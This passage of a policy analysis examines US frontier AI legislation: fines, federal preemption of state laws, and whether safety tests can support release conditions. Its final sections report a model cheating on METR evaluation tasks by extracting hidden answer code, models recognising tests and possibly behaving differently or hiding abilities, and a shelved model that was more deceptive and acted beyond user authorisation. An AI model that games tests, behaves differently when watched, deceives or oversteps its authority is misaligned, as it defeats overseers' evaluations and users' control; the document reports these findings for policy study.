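The penalties for defying an emergency order are much heavier. The civil fine is up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who wilfully breaks the order, or directs somebody else to, could also face a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to ten years in prison. The US attorney general could ask the federal district court in Washington for an injunction when a violation had occurred or was about to. If the evidence showed either, the judge would have to order compliance, without the usual proof of irreparable harm.

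In that case, the developer could not dispute the validity of a final order. It would have to challenge the order separately, and normally obey it in the meantime. The bill does let developers sue if a federal official restricts a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk without following the required procedure.

### What the fines would cost the example developer

The example developer has annual revenue of $20 billion, or about $54.8 million a day. The table compares that daily revenue with the ordinary daily fines for a breach lasting 30 days and with the fines under the emergency order for a breach lasting 45 days, which is the longest a provisional order can last.

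| Fine | Amount | Share of annual revenue | Days of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or a first violation of SB 315 or the amended RAISE Act | $1 million | 0.005% | 0.02 (26 minutes) |
| Later violation of SB 315 or the amended RAISE Act | $3 million | 0.015% | 0.05 (79 minutes) |
| RAISE Act as passed, first violation | $10 million | 0.05% | 0.18 (about 4 hours) |
| RAISE Act as passed, later violation | $30 million | 0.15% | 0.55 (13 hours) |
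| SB 1047 enrolled, first violation | $40 million | 0.2% | 0.73 (about 18 hours) |
| SB 1047 enrolled, later violation | $120 million | 0.6% | 2.2 |
| S. 2938 minimum or FRONTIER Act ordinary maximum, 30 days | $30 million | 0.15% | 0.55 (13 hours) |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order, 45 days | $450 million | 2.25% | 8.2 |

A company fined $1 million a day would owe more than California's one-off maximum of $1 million on the second day, more than the original RAISE Act's $10 million on the eleventh, and more than SB 1047's $40 million on the forty-first. The FRONTIER Act's fine of $10,000 a day would not exceed $1 million until the 101st day.

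These comparisons assume a single violation. SB 53's cap applies to each violation, so a company that failed to publish a report, broke its framework and hid an incident might owe $3 million. The state would need to prove forty violations to reach SB 1047's $40 million.

A company tempted to break the law would compare the fine with what the new model would earn. If the model brought in a tenth of the example developer's revenue, or about $5.5 million a day, launching a month early would add about $164 million in sales. Running costs would reduce the gain, but it would still probably exceed a $40 million fine and would far exceed a $1 million one.

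A company can pay a daily fine indefinitely and still make money if the fine is smaller than the model's daily profit. A fine of $1 million a day would take less than a fifth of this model's daily sales. The emergency fine of $10 million a day would exceed this model's daily sales, but it might not exceed those of a model that earned half the company's revenue. For a model that valuable, the injunction and the threat of prison would matter more than the fine.

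Fixed fines hurt small companies most. The original $10 million would have been a minor expense for the example developer but could have bankrupted a start-up with the same model and no sales. SB 1047's percentage at least varied with the cost of training. The maximum first fine would have been about $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, the smallest training cost the bill covered, and $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion.

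### Whether small fines make the duties optional

A fine equal to 26 minutes of revenue looks too small to change a large company's behaviour, and the expected cost is lower still because the company might escape the fine. The attorney general might also hesitate to spend years suing a rich company for $1 million.

Fines for breaching publication duties may not need to be large, though, because compliance costs leading developers little and anyone can see whether a framework or report is missing from a company's website. A company that refused to publish would gain little and would attract bad press and awkward questions from customers.

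The objection is much stronger for duties that would delay a valuable model. Breaking a promise to withhold a model could earn the example developer more than $100 million, and outsiders might never learn that it was supposed to wait because of the test results. Bad publicity is a weak deterrent if nobody finds out. SB 53's protections for employees who report violations help, but a $1 million fine adds little deterrence.

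After a disaster, private lawsuits could cost a developer far more than fines. The RAISE Act as passed expressly created no private right to sue over violations, and the FRONTIER Act creates one only against verifiers. Neither stops victims from suing a developer under ordinary negligence law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* cites the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A $1 billion judgment would be 5 percent of the example developer's annual revenue and a thousand times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation.

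The victims would still have to prove that the company was careless and that this caused their injuries. Tracing a cyberattack to one model could be difficult, and the company would blame the attackers. Courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of carelessness, so removing a release prohibition may have weakened private suits as well as public enforcement. Showing that a company released a model with an unlawful level of risk would help victims more than showing that it published a report late. Damages also deter less when the possible harm is larger than the company could pay for, which is most likely with start-ups and the worst catastrophes.

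The risk of losing government contracts could also put pressure on developers. If the example developer got 2 percent of its revenue from public bodies, losing that business for a year would cost it $400 million, as much as 400 fines under SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set rules for the AI systems their own governments buy, so a state could refuse to buy from a company that had broken its safety framework, but the bills do not make this automatic. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February showed that officials will use contracts to pressure an AI company, though that dispute was about limits on military use, not a breach of a safety law.

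## Federal preemption and state deployment conditions

Since 2025, members of Congress and the Trump administration have tried several times to override state AI laws. By early December 2026, none of these attempts had overridden a state frontier AI law.

No state now prohibits releasing a dangerous model, because New York removed the only clause that did. That clause barred a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The table shows how each attempt at federal preemption would have affected the clause.

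| Federal attempt | Effect on state law | Would New York's original clause survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, removed 1 July 2025 | Ten years without enforcement of state AI laws | No |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Lawsuits and funding conditions | Yes, unless a court struck it down or New York gave way |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Advice to Congress to preempt burdensome state laws | Probably not, if Congress followed the advice |
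| House discussion draft, June 2026 | Three-year bar on state laws regulating AI development | Probably, at least for public releases |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bar on new duties concerning transparency, audits and incident reports | Probably, though developers could contest it |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Trahan's revision, announced 19 November 2026 | Displaces only weaker state laws | Yes, on the announced terms |

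### The moratorium and the defence bill

Senator Ted Cruz led the effort to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, and Republicans put a version of his moratorium in a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Forty state attorneys general and hundreds of state legislators had opposed the moratorium, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that opposes federal preemption.

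The moratorium would have covered New York's prohibition, which applied only to AI developers and so could hardly have passed as a general law.

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The consumer group Public Citizen objected that this would remove state protections "without putting any federal guardrails in place", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). That attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

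### What Executive Order 14365 does

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives federal agencies four main ways to put pressure on states:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose some of their remaining money from a federal broadband programme known as BEAD, though not the money for building networks.
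- Other agencies could consider making discretionary grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce such a law while it receives the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would consider whether existing federal powers displace some state laws.

The order could have been used against disclosure laws more easily than against a release prohibition. The Commerce list has to include laws that may unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose information, and the FCC was to consider a federal disclosure standard. SB 53 is mostly about disclosure, whereas New York's original release prohibition did not require any. But Commerce could still have called the prohibition onerous, since the order does not define the word.

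The department's list was due on 11 March 2026, but it is unclear whether the department ever published it. The FCC's deadline runs from the list's publication.

The grant condition was probably the most direct threat to a release prohibition. A state that accepted the money would have agreed not to enforce its own law, so nobody would have needed to defeat the law in court. A state could have refused the money or argued in court that Congress had never authorised the condition.

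### Why an executive order cannot void a state law

Under the US Constitution, federal statutes, treaties and the Constitution itself override state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can override state law only if the president has that power from the Constitution or Congress, and Congress has passed no statute authorising the president to cancel state AI laws. The order directs agencies to act "consistent with applicable law" and calls for legislation that would preempt state laws.

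According to an analysis on Mondaq, blocking a state law would involve the Commerce Department referring it to the task force, the Justice Department suing, and a court granting an injunction. The referral is not strictly necessary, because the order lets the task force challenge laws that are not on the Commerce list. Companies have to obey the state law until a court grants an injunction.

Agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations, but only with authority from Congress. On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission lacks that authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's claim goes too far if it means that no agency can ever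 preempt state law, but it is hard to see how a policy statement could do so. The FTC's theory would not cover a release prohibition, because the order asked the FTC to address state laws that make models alter truthful outputs, and a company can comply with a release prohibition without altering any outputs.

### The Colorado case

No known suit challenges SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. The federal government's first known attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the order was against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, which required developers to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in areas such as hiring and healthcare.

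Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to challenge Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and xAI argued that the law interfered with its freedom of speech and regulated conduct outside Colorado.

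The court has not decided whether the law was constitutional. A magistrate judge paused enforcement in late April after both sides asked for a delay, partly because legislators might replace the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May that relied mainly on notices. LawFuel reported that the pause also covers the replacement and that the case was still technically active.

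The claim in that case about conduct in other states would be the most useful one against a release prohibition. Courts can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. A company that withheld a model from the whole country because of New York's clause could show a real burden. But preventing a hundred deaths is a large local benefit. In 2023 the Supreme Court also rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states. New York would probably have had the better argument.

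### The White House framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the legislative recommendation the order had called for. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" but to let states keep their general laws, including those protecting children and consumers, along with zoning and rules for their own use of AI. It also opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly.

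Under the framework, states should not penalise developers when other people use their models unlawfully, or regulate AI development, which the framework called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). New York's original clause would have conflicted with the recommendation on unlawful use, because the clause covered some harm by human users, such as a terrorist who used a model to build a biological weapon. The part about models acting on their own might have survived preemption, unless Congress treated the whole clause as an undue burden.

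### The June draft's line between development and deployment

Representative Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support preemption before Representative Lori Trahan agreed, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Their discussion draft of 4 June 2026 would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the draft would have preserved general state laws and state authority over activities "at or after" a model's deployment.

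On that wording, New York's prohibition had a good chance of surviving, because it regulated the act of deploying a model. The duties to write a safety protocol and run tests before deployment would have been much more likely to be preempted. New York might then have been able to stop a dangerous release, but without the rules that would have helped it detect the danger.

If Congress had defined deployment as giving outsiders access, the clause would probably not have affected a company's internal use of its model. A developer could also have argued that prohibiting a release regulates development in practice, because the developer has to build a safer model to comply. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* identified the line between development and deployment as an open question.

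Commentators also disagreed about whether the draft would override existing state laws. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* claimed the draft would not override them. Trahan's office is the better guide to what the sponsors wanted, and the law firm DLA Piper also thought the draft could preempt all three laws (*US Federal*).

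Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and said that the draft turned a floor into a ceiling, according to Roll Call (2026). His criticism fits the draft's rules on development but overstates how much the draft limited states' power over deployment.

### Reading section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, defined preemption differently and set no time limit on it. Section 9(b) of the House text would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. A ban on releasing a model does not clearly fall under any of them.

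The table applies the section to the six kinds of clause.

| Kind of state clause | Likely result under section 9 |
|---|---|
| Risk prohibition | Survives |
| Developer determination | The duty to make the finding survives, but a duty to file it with the state does not |
| Evaluation requirement | Falls if an outsider evaluates the model or the developer has to give access for that purpose |
| Licence | Falls |
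| Publication duty | Falls if the publication concerns catastrophic risk |
| Stop power | Probably survives |

The part on auditing preempts licences because it covers any requirement to obtain certification "or other approval as a condition of" release, if the requirement relates to reducing catastrophic risk. It would also have preempted the auditor's certificate in SB 1047's June 2024 text. But New York's original clause did not require a company to get anyone's approval.

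A developer could argue that the prohibition falls under the same heading, which also covers an outsider's assessment of whether a developer has complied with requirements on release. An attorney general who sues is, in a sense, making such an assessment. This argument is weak because it would turn a provision about auditors into a ban on enforcing almost any state safety rule for releases, which Congress could have written directly.

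Developers have a better argument under section 9(c), which preserves some state powers. It lets states regulate companies and people who use AI systems, provided that the states impose no substantive duties on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release". A developer would say this shows that Congress meant to keep states out of release decisions altogether. New York could reply that the condition limits only the exception in section 9(c), and that a law section 9(b) does not preempt needs no exception.

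New York's reply seems right as a matter of grammar, but a judge might still give weight to the word "release". The sponsors should add release prohibitions to the list of subjects if they want to preempt them, or take "release" out of the condition if they don't.

The word "new" is also unclear. It could mean state duties that go beyond the federal ones, or duties that a state creates after Congress acts. The second reading would exempt SB 53 and the other existing laws, which the sponsors clearly did not intend, since they have named those laws as targets. It would also make the ban on *enforcing* such laws largely pointless for laws already in place.

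### Whether a prohibition would conflict with the federal system

Even if section 9(b) does not cover a release prohibition, a court could find the prohibition impliedly preempted because it obstructs the purposes of the federal law. In 2000, for example, the Supreme Court held that a federal safety standard allowing carmakers to choose among restraint systems preempted a lawsuit claiming that a car should have had an airbag.

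Under the FRONTIER Act, a company may release a model even after its verifier gives it a bad report, and the secretary of commerce can intervene only over an imminent catastrophic risk. New York's clause would have applied to an unreasonable risk even if it was not imminent. A developer could similarly argue that Congress had deliberately left the decision to release such models to companies.

New York could answer that the sponsors limited preemption to the three listed subjects. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes the section as matching preemption to the functions the federal law takes over. The bill also makes the emergency procedure the only way for a *federal* official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and that provision does not mention state officials. The prohibition would probably survive, but the case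 would be close enough for a large developer to fight it for years.

If New York restored its clause and the example developer released its model with inconclusive cyber tests, the attorney general could sue, but she could no longer rely on New York's rules requiring the company to publish a safety protocol or send the state a copy. She might instead use general investigative powers, or federal reports if New York had opted in to receive them. The company would probably ask the court to decide on preemption before considering the tests, and might keep selling the model in the meantime.

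General state laws would remain available whatever happened to the prohibition, because section 9(c) expressly preserves laws that do not target AI developers. A California lawsuit may soon test how useful those laws are. On 15 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Section 9 would preempt claims under SB 53's disclosure or incident reporting rules, but not claims under ordinary consumer protection law.

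Section 9 would also preempt more state incident reporting rules than the bill's federal duties would replace. It covers reporting of safety and security incidents involving "an AI model", while the bill's own reporting duty applies only to frontier developers. A state might therefore be unable to require a report when someone steals a dangerous biology model that took little computing power to train, even though no federal rule would require one.

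### Anthropic's draft and Trahan's federal floor

The effect of Anthropic's October draft on state laws is unclear. The draft reportedly bars only other federal agencies from suspending models, so the ban would not by itself stop a state attorney general from going to court. If the draft has no preemption clause, a developer would have to rely on implied preemption. The developer could argue that Congress wanted a federal judge in Washington to block a model only when catastrophe was imminent, and that a state judge applying a looser standard would defeat that purpose.

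After the November election gave Democrats control of both chambers, Trahan changed course on preemption. A summary she released on 19 November describes "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal bill would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

A state release prohibition should pass this test easily. The FRONTIER Act has no general ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, so a state that added one would give the public more protection. States could also bring back licences and mandatory evaluations, which section 9(b) would have preempted.

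The test is harder to apply to a state law that is stricter than the federal one in some ways and weaker in others. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, while the FRONTIER Act gives them 72 hours. But SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, and the FRONTIER Act does not. If courts compare the two laws as a whole, California might lose its employee protections because its reporting deadline is longer. If they compare each provision, California loses only the deadline. Congress should require courts to compare each provision, because that keeps the stricter rule in each case and is easier for judges to apply.

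### Whether the threat of preemption made states drop release conditions

Preemption cannot explain the end of SB 1047. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, nine months before the Senate voted on the moratorium.

Federal preemption is also a poor explanation for SB 53's reliance on disclosure. Newsom signed the law in September 2025, after the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws had failed and before Republicans revived the idea in November. His working group had already recommended disclosure.

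The timing makes federal influence more plausible in New York. Governor Hochul sent legislators her rewrite of the RAISE Act in the same week that Trump signed his executive order, and the two sides agreed on a deal eight days after he signed it. She may have thought that a law matching California's would be easier to defend against the complaint that every state was making its own rules.

But a governor trying to avoid a federal challenge would have had little reason to copy SB 53. IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* reports that a leaked draft of Trump's order criticised both SB 53 and Colorado's law, though the signed order named only Colorado's. Hochul's stated reasons and the industry's lobbying explain the rewrite well enough without a federal threat. New York's legislature had also passed the prohibition on 12 June 2025, while the Senate was still considering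 the ten-year moratorium, so the prospect of losing the law for that long did not deter it.

Colorado offers the best evidence that federal pressure can weaken a state law. Its legislators replaced the discrimination law "due in part to pressure from the Trump Administration", according to National Law Review. But Governor Polis had supported the ten-year moratorium, so he may have wanted a weaker law anyway. The Colorado law also set no conditions on releasing frontier models.

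Other states kept legislating despite the threat of preemption. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it, and Illinois added audits to its frontier law a month after the House draft appeared. The threat may have made some legislators more cautious, but no statement or sequence of dates shows that it caused a state to drop a release condition.

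### The case for one national standard

Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that companies need consistent rules across all 50 states. At a December panel, he said that states might define AI products differently and that conflicting requirements hurt small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). As an example, he cited some online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it.

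Release prohibitions rarely create a real conflict between state laws. If two states set different limits on risk, a developer can obey both by following the stricter one. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois also overlap heavily and place most of their duties on large companies.

The case for a national standard is stronger when a state tries to stop a release. If a New York judge blocked a nationwide launch, people in Texas would lose access to the model too, even though they can't vote in New York. Any large state's product rules also affect people who can't vote there, but delaying a leading AI model could affect far more businesses than, for example, a rule about pork.

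In November 2025 CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Federal taxes bring in roughly 17 percent of national output, so the extra revenue would require about $3.3 trillion of additional output over the period. That is a lot to attribute to removing state laws, many of which are narrow or not yet in effect.

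The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. Wagener counted 1,134 bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Only a few of those could have affected the release of frontier models, so the $600 billion does not measure the cost of release conditions. A strict prohibition could slow adoption if it kept a useful model off the market for months, but one that blocked only very dangerous models would have little effect on a hospital or an accounting firm. A fair estimate would also count the disasters the prohibition prevented.

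### The states' reply

States answer that they are acting because Congress has not. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, told the December panel that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He also criticized the three-year freeze proposed in the June draft, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". This objection applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act as introduced, because its preemption would never expire.

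State experimentation is a good argument for leaving audits and reporting rules to states, which can compare results and correct mistakes. The argument is less convincing for catastrophic risk, because a state whose limit was too lax might learn this only after a disaster that also harmed its neighbours. Fiefia himself thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

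Congress can accept that division without removing state protections before it has replaced them with something comparable. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, told the panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them in a national law. Courts could then resolve direct conflicts under ordinary preemption rules. His approach would give companies much of the consistency they want, since states have less reason to write their own rules when the federal one is already strict. But no state currently has a release prohibition for Congress to match, so a federal law based on this approach could also lack one.

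Butler did not expect a federal AI law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one in that time. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom wrote in June that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise (*Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). A month earlier, he had warned that preemption becomes harder as states pass more laws (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands*, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress meets.

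## Whether safety tests can support a legal condition on release

A release condition faces one objection whether a state or Congress writes it: no available test can show that a frontier model is safe enough. Meta and a group of Caltech researchers made versions of this point about SB 1047, and Governor Newsom's veto message asked for rules based on better evidence. The argument runs as follows:

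1. A condition on release needs a standard that somebody can measure.
2. Current tests do not provide one.
3. The condition would therefore be arbitrary, or it would block every advanced model because no developer could prove its model safe.

Recent evidence mostly supports the claim about tests. The claim that a law needs a measurable standard is much weaker.

### One model, three scores

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and reported the results in June (METR 2026). It used software tasks to estimate the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended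 on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the group considers reliable |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

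If a statute barred the release of any model with a time horizon above 30 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under the usual scoring rule and fail under the other two. Even the pass would be doubtful, because the confidence interval for that estimate includes 30 hours.

Legislators could specify in the statute how to score cheating, but both options have problems. If cheating counts as failure, a model could stay under the time-horizon limit by cheating more. If it counts as success, the score partly measures the model's skill at finding flaws in the test software. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would want to know about that skill, but the time horizon is not supposed to measure it.

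A fixed number would also go out of date quickly. In November METR released a new version of its test with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A statute that named the June test would have needed amending within five months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report on the update, warned that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure.

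Benchmarks can also exaggerate what a model can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents succeeded at an estimated 46 percent of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Four months earlier, an older model had scored at least 11.3 hours on the benchmark. The tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks generally favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. A limit based on benchmarks might hold back a model that is much less capable in practice than its scores indicate. The gap may be smaller for hacking, where it is usually obvious whether an attack has worked.

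The GPT-5.6 Sol result is weaker evidence against testing in general. None of the bills uses a time horizon as its threshold, and the length of software task a model can finish does not show whether it can attack a power grid. Despite the unusable score, METR also judged from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. A court could use that sort of expert opinion even without a number fit for a statute. The opinion depended partly on results OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions.

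### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is in a test may behave better than it would with real users, or hide what it can do. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used 746 transcripts to test whether 12 models could tell tests from real use. It scored each model on how reliably it rated tests as more test-like than real conversations, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing and 1 to perfect sorting. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than their company's older ones.

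The researchers had told the models to look for tests, so the scores are closer to an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. The experiment did not show that models act on what they notice, though other evidence suggests that some do. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers altered internal signals associated with recognising a test and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

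This matters more for a statute when a test finds no dangerous ability. If the example developer's model writes working attack code in a test, it has that ability. If it doesn't, it may lack the ability or be holding back. A law can therefore rely on current tests more safely if it forbids release once a test finds a dangerous ability than if it permits release once a test finds none.

This is less true of tests of a model's behaviour than of tests of its abilities. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it recognises that it is in a simulation and expects no real consequences. A bad result could then be a false alarm.

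METR also worried that if future models showed fewer bad tendencies, they might have learned to avoid detection rather than become safer. It thought a traditional evaluation before release could not settle which had happened, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

A law could give outside evaluators better access to AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that this access currently depends on company policies. A bill such as S. 2938, which would let a federal department demand code and model weights, could lead to better evidence than evaluators can get now. Current tests are therefore weak partly because no such law exists.

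### How long a thorough study takes

Deep access takes time to use. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

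Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra, who thought the company had apparently crossed it. Cotra works at the group but did not describe herself as part of the study. Even after 11 weeks inside the company, outsiders had to interpret whether it had crossed its own threshold. A prosecutor would face the same difficulty under California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

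Leading models do not stay in front for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into an index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since early 2024, and that the median time in the lead has been about seven weeks. If an 11-week study had to finish before each launch, most of these models would have missed their whole time in the lead.

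However, the study of Anthropic was not a test of one model before release, and most evaluations are shorter. A legislature could require a deep study of each company once a year and a shorter test of each model. This would fit the pace of releases much better.

How much a delay hurts a company also depends on how far competitors advance in the meantime. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or roughly two points in seven weeks. For comparison, two OpenAI models released three months apart in 2024 differed by six points. A company that waited seven weeks would therefore fall only slightly behind technically, though it might lose customers who always want the best model.

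Small changes between models also make testing easier, because evaluators can focus on what differs from a version people have already used for months. But a small rise in the average score can hide a large rise in one dangerous skill, so this shortcut is risky for cyber and biological tests.

### Whether a law needs a measurable standard

American law often regulates risks that nobody can measure precisely. In negligence cases, judges and juries decide afterwards what reasonable care required. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges that sank in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. No statute required radios and most operators did not supply them, but the court decided that a careful owner would have done so.

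Agencies can also make defensible decisions without certainty. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule based on the assumption that buried nuclear waste would not leak, although the commission admitted it could not be sure. The court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise. A licensing agency for AI would have to explain its refusals, but it would not need a test that gave the same result every time.

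These examples show that a condition need not be arbitrary just because it lacks a precise measurement, but an open standard can still be hard to follow. The tugboat owners could have bought radios, but an AI company may not know of any test that would resolve its doubts. A judge would also have to choose between experts who disagreed about how to read the same results.

A reasonable care standard is more workable than a ban on "unreasonable risk" because a court can more easily find out how carefully a company tested than how large the risk was. Careful companies might still release a dangerous model under this standard, but they would know what the law required.

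### Letting uncertainty count against release

A legislature could also bar release when test results are unclear, as drug law does. The Food and Drug Administration must refuse a new drug if the company has not done adequate tests to show whether the drug is safe, and the agency does not have to prove that it is dangerous.

Critics would reply that such a rule would block every advanced AI model. They might be right if the law required proof that a model had no dangerous abilities. A drug company can usually run a trial to find out whether its drug is safe, but an AI developer may have no test that could provide the required proof. In that case, putting the burden of proof on developers would amount to a ban, and the rule's supporters should defend it as one.

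A law could also allow limited release. Under the Romney group's 2024 framework, officials could have licensed a risky model for vetted customers only. Companies already adjust their safeguards to a model's assessed abilities. In July, 13 days after the unusable time horizon was published, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classed GPT-5.6 Sol as "High capability" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and the company released the model with additional safeguards. A statute could similarly require stronger safeguards when tests are inconclusive and reserve refusal for irreversible releases, such as publishing the weights of a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

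### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers already withhold models because of test results. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did more than users had authorised without checking with them (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users accurately what it had done.

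The GPT-6.1 Astra case is good evidence that tests can be useful enough to stop a launch. OpenAI could compare the model with the previous one and see that it was worse in ways that mattered, without having to prove that it would cause harm or calculate its probability. A law could use the same method by requiring a developer to explain or correct any significant decline in safety from one model to the next.

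The OpenAI case is weaker evidence that a court or an agency could enforce a release condition. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not identify in its account. Without knowing the tests or the pass mark, an outsider could not have applied OpenAI's standard to another company's model, or checked that OpenAI applied it consistently. Jain said that safety and alignment involve "a trade-off". Unlike a company, which can make that trade-off privately, a regulator would have to justify it to the companies it refused.

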